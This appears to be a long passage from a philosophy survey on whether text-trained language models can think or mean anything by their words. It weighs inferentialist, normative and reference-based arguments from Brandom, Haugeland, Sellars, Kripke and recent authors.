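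This argument comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. The best way to predict the next line of a proof may be to work out what follows from the previous one, and a model that did this would be sensitive to inference. Sambrotta could reply that the model would still be tracking inferences for the sake of prediction. But the goldfish example is less helpful once developers train models with automatic checkers, which reward correct solutions whether or not they are the usual ones. The model is then shaped by a standard other than how often people write something. To maintain that it has learned only statistical norms, a critic has to show that training against such a standard cannot teach the model to respond to it.

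Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a similar case about models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Such a system may generate several solutions and select the one that is most common, most consistent or highest scoring. Keshet denies that in doing so it weighs them as competing reasons or endorses one as its own conclusion. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room is malfunctioning, but it has not made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks that people can likewise judge a model's outputs correct or incorrect, but that the model has not committed itself to anything.

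Keshet, who is mainly interested in moral responsibility, argues that models cannot undertake commitments because they have no original content. Brandom explains original content in terms of commitments, so a critic who uses both arguments reasons in a circle. A critic who relies on Brandom therefore needs a different reason to deny that models undertake commitments, one that does not assume their states are about nothing.

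### Caring about being right

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He held that caring is essential for having a mind at all, according to the publisher of *Giving a Damn* (2016), a collection of essays on his work.

Haugeland's 1979 essay is about what it takes to understand ordinary text. If someone tells you that they left their raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet, you know from common sense about coats and bathtubs, not from grammar, that "it" is the raincoat. Language models now handle such sentences easily. Haugeland thought that other texts demand more. To follow a story about guilt or self-respect, a reader has to see why people care what sort of person they are, and he argued that only a being that cares about who it is can see this. In his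 view, giving a computer more facts would therefore not enable it to follow such a story.

In later essays, Haugeland extended the argument from stories to objects. If a chess player notices that both of her bishops are on white squares, although one started on black and she has not promoted a pawn, she has to find out what went wrong and correct it, or she will no longer be playing chess. The rules specify how a bishop moves, but she has to insist that the pieces obey them. In *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998), Haugeland argued that thinking about objects requires a similar insistence. An astronomer whose observations contradict an accepted theory must first check the observations. If the conflict persists, the astronomer may have to change the methods or the theory, or eventually abandon a whole way of doing astronomy. Haugeland held that thinkers have to take responsibility for the standards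 themselves, as well as for meeting them.

Haugeland's argument differs from those of Schlangen and Sambrotta, who hold that a speaker has to answer to other people. Nobody else can care on the astronomer's behalf, and a community that ignored the contradictions would be as irresponsible as an individual who did. Haugeland can therefore explain how a whole community can be wrong, because the objects may behave in ways that its standards rule out. For the same reason, someone could accept his argument but reject the claim that only a social practice can fix what is correct.

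Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies Haugeland's 1979 essay to language models, drawing on Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who influenced much of Haugeland's work. Lemelin argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible, and uses Haugeland to criticize "additive" theories of understanding. On an additive theory, a person who understands language has the same skill with words that a machine might have, plus something else. On the "transformative" alternative, caring changes the skill itself. If that is right, developers could not make a fluent model understand by adding a separate component that makes it care.

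People often know things they do not care about. A tourist office clerk who tells the fortieth visitor of the day that the museum closes at five may not care when it closes, but still knows. Haugeland could answer that understanding requires only the capacity to care, which the clerk exercises elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder to say what a language model lacks. A model that runs a program, finds that the result contradicts its earlier calculation and goes back to check both is doing some of what the astronomer does. Haugeland would say that this only imitates responsibility if nothing is at stake for the model. But he then needs to explain what having something at stake involves, beyond a disposition to do this kind of checking. If the answer is that the thinker must have feelings, the argument depends on consciousness.

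Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious language model with goals might mean nothing by its words. He compares it to someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copyist is conscious and aims to draw the signs accurately, but the inscription has meaning only for those who can read it. To mean something, the model would also need what Krzanowski calls epistemic commitment, which involves having beliefs that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. He regards the lack of this commitment as a conceptual gap that greater size or complexity alone would not close.

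The example of copying hieroglyphs shows that someone can consciously and deliberately produce signs without understanding them. It is less helpful as a picture of a language model, because the copyist could not answer a question written in hieroglyphs or point out that two inscriptions contradict each other. Krzanowski accepts that it is logically possible for norms to emerge from a sufficiently complex organization, but he denies that current models contain any mechanism that would produce them. He therefore challenges the other side to explain where the commitment would come from, but does not show that no explanation is possible. He also says that the particular biological or social route to meaning does not matter, so on his view a thinker needs norms but need not learn them from a community.

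### Respect and the concept of truth

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, develops Haugeland's remark into an argument about what speakers owe each other. It begins with what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the person you are talking to wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. If they have asked a question, this usually means trying to give a relevant, informative and true answer.

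A cooperative conversation is a joint project, and Almotahari compares it to a contract. Suppose you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether they need help. They say yes, and you reply that you were just curious and wish them luck. You have broken an understanding that you set up. People who do their part in such a project are entitled to expect the same from you, so if someone has discursive respect for you, you ought to have it for them.

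Almotahari then asks what people owe to chatbots. If you walk away from someone who is mid-sentence, you owe them an apology or an explanation, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would have to return it. Almotahari suggests that we owe present-day models no such respect because, unlike people, they are not vulnerable to being made to feel small by disrespect.

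The second half of the argument connects respect with meaning, using Michael Dummett's comparison between truth and winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and other results, but did not know that players try to win, would not have the concept of winning. Similarly, Almotahari argues, you do not understand what it is for an English sentence to be true unless you know how to regulate your assertions to get things right for your listener. When you do this, you exercise discursive respect. Since models are incapable of that respect, Almotahari concludes, they do not understand what it is for a sentence to be true. It is then hard to see how they could know what the sentence means.

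Almotahari considers the reply that an inability need not be a lack of knowledge, since a violinist with an injured hand still knows how to play the *Kreutzer Sonata*. But the violinist only needs an obstacle removed, whereas a language model would need to gain the vulnerability that makes others owe it respect. Saying that meaning is inferential role does not help either, because anyone who grasps a sentence's inferential role should also understand what it would take for the sentence to be true.

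Almotahari presents this as a doubt that enthusiasts have to answer, and allows that models may have beliefs and knowledge about the world. The argument therefore counts more directly against a model's grasp of language than against its capacity for thought. It supports the negative view only if we add the claim, which Davidson accepted, that thought depends on language.

The link between vulnerability and knowledge is the weakest part of the argument. A god whom no insult could harm would lack the vulnerability that Almotahari describes, but it would be odd to conclude that such a god could not understand what it is for a sentence to be true. A con artist who respects no one seems to understand this very well, since lying successfully depends on it. The example of the browser tab is not fully independent evidence either, because most people already assume that nobody is at the other end.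 Someone who thought otherwise might well feel that they had been rude. Almotahari attributes such feelings to pretense, like the discomfort some players feel when a video game rewards them for hurting a virtual dog.

### A missing ability or a missing status

If language models lack an ability that thinking requires, someone may find a way to give it to them, but if they lack a status, better models will not help. For example, a visitor in the public gallery of a courtroom may know more law than the judge, but the visitor's opinion is not a verdict because the visitor does not hold the judge's office.

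Sambrotta describes the problem as a lack of normative status, which is more fundamental than any limitation of architecture or training, so better conversation would not be enough to solve it. But on Brandom's account, statuses exist because people treat one another as having them, so people could seemingly give models the status by holding them to what they produce. Users already do something like this when they complain that an answer contradicts an earlier one. Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's theory to reach the opposite conclusion from Sambrotta's, arguing that any AI system able to offer reasons and ask others for theirs can have a place in the space of reasons.

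To resist this, a critic has to explain why it is a mistake to treat a model as committed to a claim but not to treat a person that way, presumably by pointing to something about the model. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, offers such an explanation, starting from a dispute about scientific publishing. The journal *Nature* and two associations of editors had opposed naming ChatGPT as an author because, even if it could contribute to research, it could not take responsibility for its output. Sambrotta thinks this concedes too much because, on his view, a system that cannot take responsibility does not understand what it produces and is not a competent user of language.

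Sambrotta argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can assess its performances as right or wrong and teach it by sanctioning its mistakes. For example, we blame a roommate for eating our leftovers partly to stop them from doing it again. He argues that machines cannot appreciate punishments and rewards as such because they cannot suffer or enjoy anything. In *Beyond Observable Performance*, Tinto (2026) also argues that something can understand language only if it is open to sanction, because meeting external criteria is not the same as taking part in a community's practices.

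On this version of the view, text-trained systems lack the status because they lack an ability. Sambrotta accepts that future AI systems might be agents with rights and responsibilities, and in his 2026 commentary he also allows that later developments may narrow the gap. Tying the status to an ability makes the view easier to defend, since its defenders no longer have to treat the exclusion of machines as a brute social fact. But they still have to explain what sanctions are for. If sanctions are meant to change behavior, training can do that without hurting the model. If the suffering itself matters, a critic must explain why being wrong about 7 + 5 should require the capacity to feel bad about it.

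A critic could instead insist that no ability would ever be enough. No new model could then refute the view, but the view would be harder to justify, because we never observe a person's normative status apart from what they do and how others treat them. If neither could ever count in favor of a machine, the critic would need some other reason for counting them in favor of people.

### Small children

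A fifteen-month-old who points at a cat and says "dog" cannot give a reason for saying it or take responsibility for the standards of zoology. If thought requires these abilities, the child does not think that the animal is a dog. Schlangen emphasizes how adults respond. He cites a study by Roberta Golinkoff in which about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged one to one and a half led to repair, the process of clearing up a misunderstanding. Adults treat the child's word as an attempt to follow a norm and show the child how to follow it correctly.

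This describes how a child comes to follow norms, but does not settle what the child can think before then. Adults treat the child as a participant early, partly because they expect the child to become able to answer for what it says. That expectation is usually correct, but what a child thinks today can hardly depend on what the child will be able to do in five years. If being treated as a participant were enough, a language model could qualify too.

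Almotahari accepts part of this consequence. Very young children do not make assertions in his strict sense, because adults do not expect them to cooperate as equals and instead manage the conversation for them. He says the same of some people with mental disabilities. Both groups can still pass on knowledge, though in a different way. A toddler, unlike a language model, can be hurt by how people treat them. But both would have to acquire new skills before they could regulate their assertions, so the comparison with an injured violinist fits neither.

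Critics of language models can avoid drawing an abrupt boundary by saying that participation comes in degrees. A three-year-old who insists that it is not bedtime because it is still light is giving a reason, even if it is a bad one, and may give it up when a parent explains that it stays light later in summer. But a critic who accepts degrees of participation cannot exclude a language model merely because it falls short of an adult. The critic has to maintain, with Sambrotta, that the child participates a little and the model does not participate at all. When the child is saying its first words and cannot yet give reasons, this contrast rests mainly on the child's feelings and on what the child will later become.

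## The case that text-trained systems can meet the condition

Nobody can learn a first language by studying its rules, because the learner would already need a language to understand them. Children must begin by speaking as the rules require before they grasp the rules. Wilfrid Sellars explained how children do this, and his explanation is a natural starting point for people who think that a language model could have thoughts. They accept that a thinker must be subject to shared standards of correctness, but deny that learning from text prevents a system from being subject to them.

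### Pattern-governed behavior

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars looked for something between obeying a rule and happening to conform to one, and he found an example in honeybees. A bee that has found clover returns to the hive and performs a dance that directs other bees to the clover. The bee does not intend its movements to form a dance, but it is no accident that they do. Such dances helped bees survive, so each turn and wiggle occurs partly because of the whole pattern. Sellars called this kind of behavior pattern-governed.

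When children learn to talk, their parents shape their behavior, as natural selection shaped the behavior of the bees. Parents encourage speech that fits the norms of the language and discourage speech that does not. Sellars later explained this by distinguishing rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how something ought to be. For example, a clock ought to strike on the hour. The clock cannot understand this rule, but its owner can, and so has a reason to repair it if it strikes late. A child who is learning English ought to call red things "red". A toddler cannot understand that rule, but the parents can, and the child comes to speak correctly because they act on it. Eventually the child learns to talk about what people say, and can then correct its own speech and other people's.

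Something similar may be true of a language model. Most of the people who wrote its training text were following norms when they drew conclusions, objected to other people's and withdrew claims they could not defend. As Leighton points out, if writers regularly infer "X is warm-blooded" from "X is a mammal", a model trained on their text will learn the pattern. Given "Whales are mammals", it will assign a high probability to "Whales are warm-blooded". It does so because writers treated the inference as a good one, much as the child says "red" because the parents treated it as the right word.

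The comparison with a child learning from its parents is imperfect. Parents respond to what their child says, whereas the people who wrote the training text never saw anything the model produced. Training also adjusts the model toward the text where the text is wrong, as in the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory. But children learn a great deal from speech they overhear, and they learn their parents' mistakes too. The training text also includes arguments in which people correct such mistakes, so a model that predicts the text well has to predict the corrections as well.

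A more serious difficulty is that the comparison fits Brandom's parrot equally well, because the parrot says "red" only as a result of its trainer knowing what red things are called. Sellars's account therefore helps the model's case only if the model has learned much more of the pattern than the parrot has, including the links between claims.

### What follows from "this is scarlet"

Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) makes these links the test of understanding. In Brandom's terminology, a sentient creature is consciously aware of its surroundings, like a dog looking for a way around a fence, and a sapient creature can grasp concepts and reason with them. A thermostat responds to the temperature but is neither sentient nor sapient. Simonelli argues that a system could be sapient without being sentient, though Sambrotta notes that many philosophers think sapience presupposes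 sentience.

Simonelli holds that having a concept means having mastered the inferential role of a word. Text contains many examples of what people infer from what, so he thinks training on text could in principle be enough for mastery. A language model might then understand what it was saying without being aware of anything. Simonelli grants that every familiar sapient being is also sentient. But until recently everything that could talk was an animal, so we would have found sapience and sentience together whether or not understanding depends on awareness.

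Color words look like a hard case for this view because knowing what scarlet is seems to require having seen it. Suppose a speaker says of a scarf, "This is scarlet." The claim implies that the scarf is red and that it is colored, and it rules out that the scarf is green all over or colorless. But being red does not imply being scarlet, since a red scarf might be crimson.

Sellars called inferences of this kind material inferences, because they depend on the content of the claims and not only on their logical form. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, illustrate his defense of them with the inference from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit". Sellars held that the inference is good as it stands, with no unstated premise that all apples are fruits. Arai and Tsugawa observe that programmers built rules of logic into older AI systems, whereas language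 models pick up material inferences from how people use words.

A system might give correct answers about scarlet simply because its training text contained them. It is more revealing to give the system new information and see which claims it keeps. A competent speaker who had called the scarf scarlet, and therefore red, would respond as follows:

| New information | "It is scarlet" | "It is red" |
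|---|---|---|
| The scarf is crimson. | Withdraw | Keep |
| The scarf is navy blue. | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| The scarf is silk. | Keep | Keep |
| The shop has orange lighting, and nobody has seen the scarf in daylight. | Suspend judgment | Suspend judgment |

A system that had learned only that "scarlet" and "red" often occur together would have no basis for treating crimson and navy blue differently. An examiner can also invent a word, such as "velline", and tell the system that it means a dark shade of scarlet. The system should then infer that a velline scarf is red and deny that it is green, although the word never appeared in its training text.

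The example of the orange lighting depends on the difference between how things look and how they are. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars imagined a shop assistant, John, who discovers that electric light makes a blue tie look green. John learns to say that the tie "looks green", which lets him describe his experience without claiming that the tie is green. Sellars concluded that a speaker can't report even a color without knowing something about the conditions in which people can tell colors by looking.

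Capable models can answer all of these questions, which is evidence that they have mastered the word. A teacher has the same kind of evidence about a pupil, who also answers only a few of the possible questions. A speaker with full mastery would also give the same answers in other conversations, and experiments would need to test whether models do.

Sambrotta objects to separating sapience from sentience. He thinks models lack accountability as well as awareness, and that sapience is impossible without accountability. His objection therefore does not depend on the claim that understanding has to feel like something. To answer him, Simonelli's supporters have to show that a model can give reasons and answer for its claims, as well as draw the right conclusions from them.

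### Giving reasons and answering for them

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, judges AI systems by whether they can offer reasons and ask for them, and argues that the complexity of their neural networks does not disqualify them from being rational agents. We seem to judge people the same way. A patient who asks a doctor to justify a diagnosis expects to hear about symptoms and test results, and can assess these without knowing anything about the doctor's brain.

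Models assess what people claim. If a user says that a museum is closed on Mondays and then plans to visit it next Monday, a model can point out the conflict and ask which claim is right. This is at least part of scorekeeping, although according to *Asymmetric Communication*, models only produce candidate moves in the game, and humans decide what standing the moves have. Anyone who thinks a real scorekeeper does more has to say what else it does. If the rest consists only of further moves in the game, developers could try to build a model that makes them.

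A model's stated reasons may have played no part in producing its answer. People also sometimes give reasons that did not influence them, and their listeners can still judge whether those reasons are good. But if someone's stated reasons never affected what they later claimed or did, we would stop regarding the person as committed to them. What happens inside a system may therefore matter, even if nobody has to inspect it in an ordinary conversation. Marchettoni thinks giving AI systems a place in the space of reasons reopens the debate about how transparent algorithms should be.

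Leighton requires less of models, distinguishing between responding to norms and owning them. A system responds to norms if it tracks them, adjusts its outputs and corrects mistakes in ways that help people coordinate. To own norms, it must also treat its claims as commitments for which others can hold it accountable.

Leighton uses the example of a claim about when a train will arrive. Listeners are entitled to treat it as a claim about the world only if people can challenge it, it is open to correction, and the evidence against it includes things people can observe, such as an empty platform at 3:15 when the train was due at 3. A conversation with a language model can satisfy these conditions. When the user reports that no train has come, the model can withdraw its claim and suggest another route.

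Leighton traces this behavior to feedback training. Raters preferred answers that corrected errors, so the model became more likely to answer a complaint with an apology and a correction. The same process could produce a model that apologizes when the complaint is unfounded. If a user insists that the capital of France is Lyon, a speaker responsive to the norm should disagree. A model that agreed would be responding to the user's displeasure rather than to a mistake.

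Leighton assumes that models have no beliefs, so anyone who thinks they could have thoughts has to go beyond Leighton's position. One option is to say that thinking requires responsiveness but not ownership. This fits young children, who can give up a claim for a good reason long before anyone holds them responsible for what they say. But it conflicts with Brandom's theory, on which a claim has its content because of the commitments a speaker undertakes in making it.

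The other option is to argue that a model could come to take responsibility for its claims. Suppose a model planning a journey discovers that it has misread a timetable. It tells the user, then finds and reworks every later step that relied on the mistake, although nobody has complained. It is then treating its earlier claim as something it has to answer for. Almotahari or Haugeland would object that nothing is at stake for the model. But Brandom's account of commitment does not obviously require anything to be at stake, provided that others can hold the model to its claims and the model can adjust what it does accordingly.

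Pete Wolfendale, an independent philosopher, reaches a conclusion closer to Leighton's. *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* quotes and summarizes his essay, which compares what models produce to rumors. People can interpret a rumor, question it and trace it to its sources even if no one person intended it to take the form it has. Wolfendale does not think current models have beliefs or a stable view of the world. He thinks people differ from them because we can ask a person for reasons and change the person's mind, a standard that a future system could in principle meet.

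### Raters as a linguistic community

If models are subject to norms, someone has to establish those norms. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that people do this partly by rating what the models produce. They propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, on which truth depends on what the users of a language accept in their dealings with one another. They think no other theory can work, because a model trained only on text has contact with the world only through people. They argue that if someone replaced every instance of "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe that apples are rainbow-colored.

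In the form of feedback training that Arai and Tsugawa describe, people compare answers to the same question and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score, *r*. For each pair of answers, the training program tries to make this quantity smaller:

−ln σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

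If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the rejected answer a score of 1, the quantity is about 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the quantity rises to about 1.31, and the program adjusts the reward model more strongly toward the raters' choice. Feedback training then relies on the reward model's scores.

Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a sanction in Brandom's sense, and hold that people's preferences determine which answers are correct. They add that language models can now rate one another's answers, and conclude that norms can exist in an exchange that includes no humans.

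This theory has the same problem as the view that a community can never be wrong. If raters prefer an answer that says goldfish have a three-second memory, the formula favors it, and a consensus theorist cannot say the raters made a mistake. Arai and Tsugawa count Brandom as a consensus theorist, but Brandom denies that any community's verdict settles what is correct. Someone who thinks models can follow norms does not need the consensus theory anyway. They could say that raters are like parents, who can teach a child to answer to a standard that they sometimes fail to meet themselves.

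In the apple example, suppose someone changed only the one sentence, so that it called apples rainbow-colored. It would conflict with descriptions of red apples in recipes, paintings and fairy tales elsewhere in the text. To remove every conflict, they would also have to change what the text said about fire engines, rainbows and much else. Eventually "rainbow-colored" would play the role that "red" plays now, and it would be unclear whether the model had a false belief about apples or had learned a different word for red. Unlike the model, a child whose parents played this trick could check what they said by looking at an apple.

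### Perception and action

Sellars himself thought that looking at the apple matters. He held that people who know a language can do more than move from one claim to another. They make what he called language-entry transitions when they respond to what they perceive, as when someone sees a scarlet scarf and says "This is scarlet." They make language-exit transitions when their words lead to action, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it. A system trained only on text could learn that scarlet things are red, but it could not pick the scarlet scarf out of a pile.

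In *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (2023), Simonelli had already argued that these transitions are not part of what words mean. The paper distinguishes strong inferentialism, which explains a sentence's meaning partly by rules that connect it with perception and action, from hyper-inferentialism, which uses only rules that connect sentences with other sentences. Philosophers generally regard Brandom as a strong inferentialist, but Simonelli argues that Brandom is a hyper-inferentialist.

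Simonelli thinks strong inferentialism is circular. Suppose the meaning of "This is scarlet" includes a rule that people may say it when they see that something is scarlet. Seeing *that* something is scarlet takes more than having a certain sensation, and it seems to require already having the concept of scarlet. The rule would then presuppose the concept it was supposed to explain.

If hyper-inferentialism is right, lacking perception does not prevent a system from understanding a word such as "red". But relations between sentences may not be enough to determine what a word is about. "Scarlet" is related to "red" much as "emerald" is related to "green", since each shade implies its color and each color excludes the other. We can distinguish the two pairs by adding that blood is red and grass is green, but then something has to make "blood" about blood. Hattiangadi and Schoubye likewise reject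 the proposal that relations between concepts, such as their roles in reasoning, are enough to define meanings.

A defender can reply that English speakers have already connected these words with the world, and a newcomer can rely on those connections. A person blind from birth can know that scarlet is a shade of red and rely on others to say which scarf is scarlet. Wolfendale makes a similar point about black holes and stock markets, which most people can discuss only because they trust experts. Leighton adds that symbols generally depend on people to keep them in line with the world. A thermometer responds to the temperature by itself, but someone has to revise a map of Pittsburgh when the city builds a new street.

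These examples show that a speaker can rely on others for some of the connections, but they don't show that a speaker could do so for all of them. The blind person can touch the scarf, put it on and ask whose it is, while a model trained only on text has no such connections of its own.

The objection is much less effective against a model that accepts images or uses software tools, since such a model can describe a photograph of the scarf and then order one in the same color. Arai and Tsugawa accept that a model trained on text alone could satisfy only hyper-inferentialism, while a model also trained on other kinds of data might satisfy strong inferentialism. As Schlangen argued, connecting words with pictures does not make a system a participant in norms. But Sellars also required a speaker to be able to move from perception to language and from language to action, and models have begun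 to meet that requirement.

### Mastery or a description of behavior

A critic might accept that a model responds to every question about scarlet as a competent speaker would, but object that this only describes its behavior. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its replies. Within that limit, the machine would give the replies that a person who understood "scarlet" might give, but without inferring anything.

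Researchers can respond by examining how a model produces its answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws on such research to argue that models form internal structures usefully comparable to human conceptual and factual understanding, and so do more than tally which words occur together, although they also work very differently from human thought. If a model uses the same internal structure to conclude that scarlet, crimson and velline scarves are all red, it is not looking up each answer separately, as Block's machine would.

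Arai and Tsugawa raise the further difficulty that Brandom's theory is about commitments to whole claims, while a network processes long lists of numbers. Researchers may not find anything in those numbers that corresponds to a single claim. This mismatch does not rule out that language models are sapient, a question Arai and Tsugawa leave open. Brandom attributes commitments to speakers, not to parts of their brains, and we can hold a person to the claim "This is scarlet" without finding that sentence in their neurons.

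Evidence about mechanisms does not answer Kripke's skeptic, but the skeptic's puzzle also applies to people, so it is no reason to deny mastery only to models.

Arai and Tsugawa suggest that behavior can be both regular and subject to norms. They draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between external and internal points of view. An external observer might notice only that cars usually stop at red lights, while a driver with the internal point of view regards the red light as a reason to stop and criticizes drivers who ignore it. The observer's description is accurate, but it does not show that the drivers follow no rule. Similarly, an accurate description of a model's outputs as regularities leaves open whether the model is following a norm.

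It does not follow that the model has an internal point of view. Hart's drivers stop at red lights and also hold themselves and other drivers to the rule. Sellars thought children reach a similar stage when they can criticize what people say, including what they have said themselves. A model would have to do this with "scarlet" too, for instance by objecting when a user calls a crimson scarf scarlet and by applying the same standard to its own earlier description. On Sellars's account, children also learn to do this through training, so having been trained would not set the model apart.

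## The case that their words have content but they have no thoughts

A station departure board shows the words "The 9:15 to Leeds is running late." The sentence is true or false, and a traveler can misread it, but nobody thinks the board has a belief about trains. People who hold the intermediate view, including Leighton, think a language model's sentences are like this. The content of such a sentence is derived because the norms of English determine what would make it correct, whether a railway clerk or a machine produces it.

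The comparison is incomplete because a person wrote the board's sentence, or at least its template, whereas a model often produces sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the idea that models resemble photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written but create no content. They argue that this idea can allow for new sentences, because new text may still get its meaning from the human text it is based on.

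New names are harder to explain. Suppose a model checks a program, finds a fault that nobody had noticed, and calls it "Gremlin" in its report. The name seems to refer to the fault, but it cannot have inherited this reference from a human author, since no one has used it that way. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. A defender of the intermediate view could answer that English has a convention for introducing names and that the model's report follows it. This answer works only if a sentence can introduce a name without anyone intending it to, which critics will deny.

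### Why words may need less than thoughts

Philosophers use different theories to explain the content of mental states and the content of words. Many early discussions of language models applied theories of mental states. According to one such theory, a state is about Birmingham only if it has some causal link with Birmingham and the system has acquired a function that concerns things in the world, as a frog's brain has the function of helping it catch flies.

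A model can probably meet the requirement for a causal link. We can think about Aristotle, even though our only link to him is through texts and other people's testimony. It is harder to show that a model has a function that concerns the world, because its only task in pretraining is to predict words from other words. If someone invented a language with an intricate grammar and no meanings, and filled a library with it, a model trained on the library could become fluent even though its words would be about nothing. So success at prediction does not, in general, require a function that concerns the world.

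This example does not settle the matter for English. Many patterns in English text exist because of how the world is, and a network might come to track the world to predict them. Feedback on whether answers are true might also give a model the right sort of function. But anyone who doubts that models meet these demands can still ask whether the models' words have content.

Using words meaningfully may take less than having a thought, because words belong to a language that existed before the speaker did. Paul Grice explained the meaning of words by what speakers intend to get across, which seems to make thoughts necessary. But his account could be true of how a convention begins without being true of what it takes to use it later. People may once have had to intend something by "late" for the word to acquire its meaning, but a departure board can now display it without intending anything.

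### Naming practices and the functions of words

Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) describes how people who use a name share a body of information that they associate with its bearer, some of which may be false. Evans called people who know the bearer and can add to this information "producers", and people who only pick up what is already in circulation "consumers". Everyone now alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we can all still use it to refer to him.

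A language model looks like a consumer of names. It can repeat, rephrase and expand on what people associate with Aristotle, but its use of his name depends on others having known him. A community made up only of consumers could never have started the practice of using the name.

Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, largely because many names have more than one bearer and something has to settle which one a speaker means. A defender of the intermediate view needs a substitute for that intention, such as the surrounding conversation, so Evans's account supports the view only after some revision. The account also requires a consumer to store information about the bearer, and a critic may say that a system that stores information about Aristotle already has states about him.

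Ruth Millikan's theory requires less of the speaker. She treats words and sentence forms as devices that people keep copying because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. People keep making statements, for example, partly because statements can give hearers true beliefs. A statement does this by corresponding to a state of affairs, which gives it a truth condition. On this theory, a sentence gets its content from this history of copying, even if nobody had a belief when producing it.

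It then matters whether a model's words derive from ours. If an ant's trail happens to spell "Rome burned", the marks do not count as words, because earlier uses of those words had no influence on the ant. A model writes "Rome burned" because of how people have used those words, but so does a crude program that chooses each word based only on the one before it. A defender can say that a language model has picked up far more of what leads people to choose a word, including what the word is for. But this is a difference of degree, and the theory does not specify how much is enough.

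### Chains of use

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that names in a model's output refer to the same people and things as they do when we use them. He draws on Kripke's account of names, in which someone names a child and other people pick up the name and pass it on. Later uses refer to that child because a chain of use leads back to the naming. Speakers can therefore refer to someone by name while knowing almost nothing about them. If someone's only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb, the belief is false, but it is still about Einstein.

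Koch assumes that models have no mental states, at least in the sense that we do, so he asks what a name in a model's output refers to and sets aside what the model might intend to refer to. If a random letter generator produced "Kripke was a philosopher", the result would not be a sentence of English. Koch thinks a model is different because its training connects its words with ours.

Kripke said that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. According to Koch, this intention serves to keep the use of the name continuous, and a model's design does the same, because developers build models to use words as the training texts use them. Koch also interprets Kripke's requirement weakly, as requiring only that speakers not intend to use the name differently. A model without intentions meets this requirement automatically.

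Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, replies that the requirement is now too weak. If a woman used the name "Barack Obama" several times but then told us she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would doubt that she had referred to him. Green thinks speakers must intend to use the name as others do, although the intention need not be conscious. He also points out that Koch's argument does not cover words such as "not", "all" and "must", whose meaning is hard to explain by what they refer to.

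Green's own argument relies on J. L. Austin's classification of what people do when they speak. A person who knows no Swahili might say "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. Austin called this a phatic act. Someone who knows the sentence means that the dog barks can perform a locutionary act, and someone who also commits to its truth performs an illocutionary act. In Green's view, even the speaker who knows no Swahili can say something true, so the words must keep their usual meaning in a phatic act. Dust that settled in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar had no influence on where it fell. Models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform at least phatic acts and that their words have their usual meaning. He leaves open whether models understand any of the words they produce.

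Sensitivity to grammar cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose a hobbyist invents a grammar, and a program that follows it produces strings that happen to look like Swahili. The program has not produced any Swahili, because its strings have no historical connection with Swahili speakers. Koch's chains provide that kind of connection. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends the Kripkean account against Green's alternative, and on this point his argument seems stronger.

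### What the designers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* agrees with Koch that a model's words can refer but denies that a chain of use connects them with ours. According to the essay, training uses people's posts only as data about word sequences, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant was trying to say. In its view, a model's words refer because the model's designers succeeded in building something that uses words as we do.

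The essay compares this to a bank's computer that emails a father and son who are both called Samuel. Although nobody at the bank is thinking of either Samuel, each email refers to one of them because the bank and its customers set up the system to work that way. A thermostat can likewise display a truth about the temperature because its makers designed it to. A copy of ChatGPT that came into existence by accident, without any human text, would state no truths.

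The comparison with counting words is not entirely fair to Koch. Counting "and" in Kant's books does not teach anyone to use the word, whereas a model does learn to use "Kant". Designers' intentions also seem too general to determine what a particular sentence means. If a company builds a model to write fake reviews, the sentence "The battery lasts all day" can still be false of the battery, even though nobody at the company meant it to be true or had heard of the product. At most, the designers need to have intended the model to use English as English speakers do, and the norms of English then determine what the sentence means.

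### Norms without grounding

The symbol grounding problem, named by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is to explain how symbols could get their meaning from anything but more symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated how it applies to language models with a story about an octopus that taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them. When the other person, running from a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not help because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

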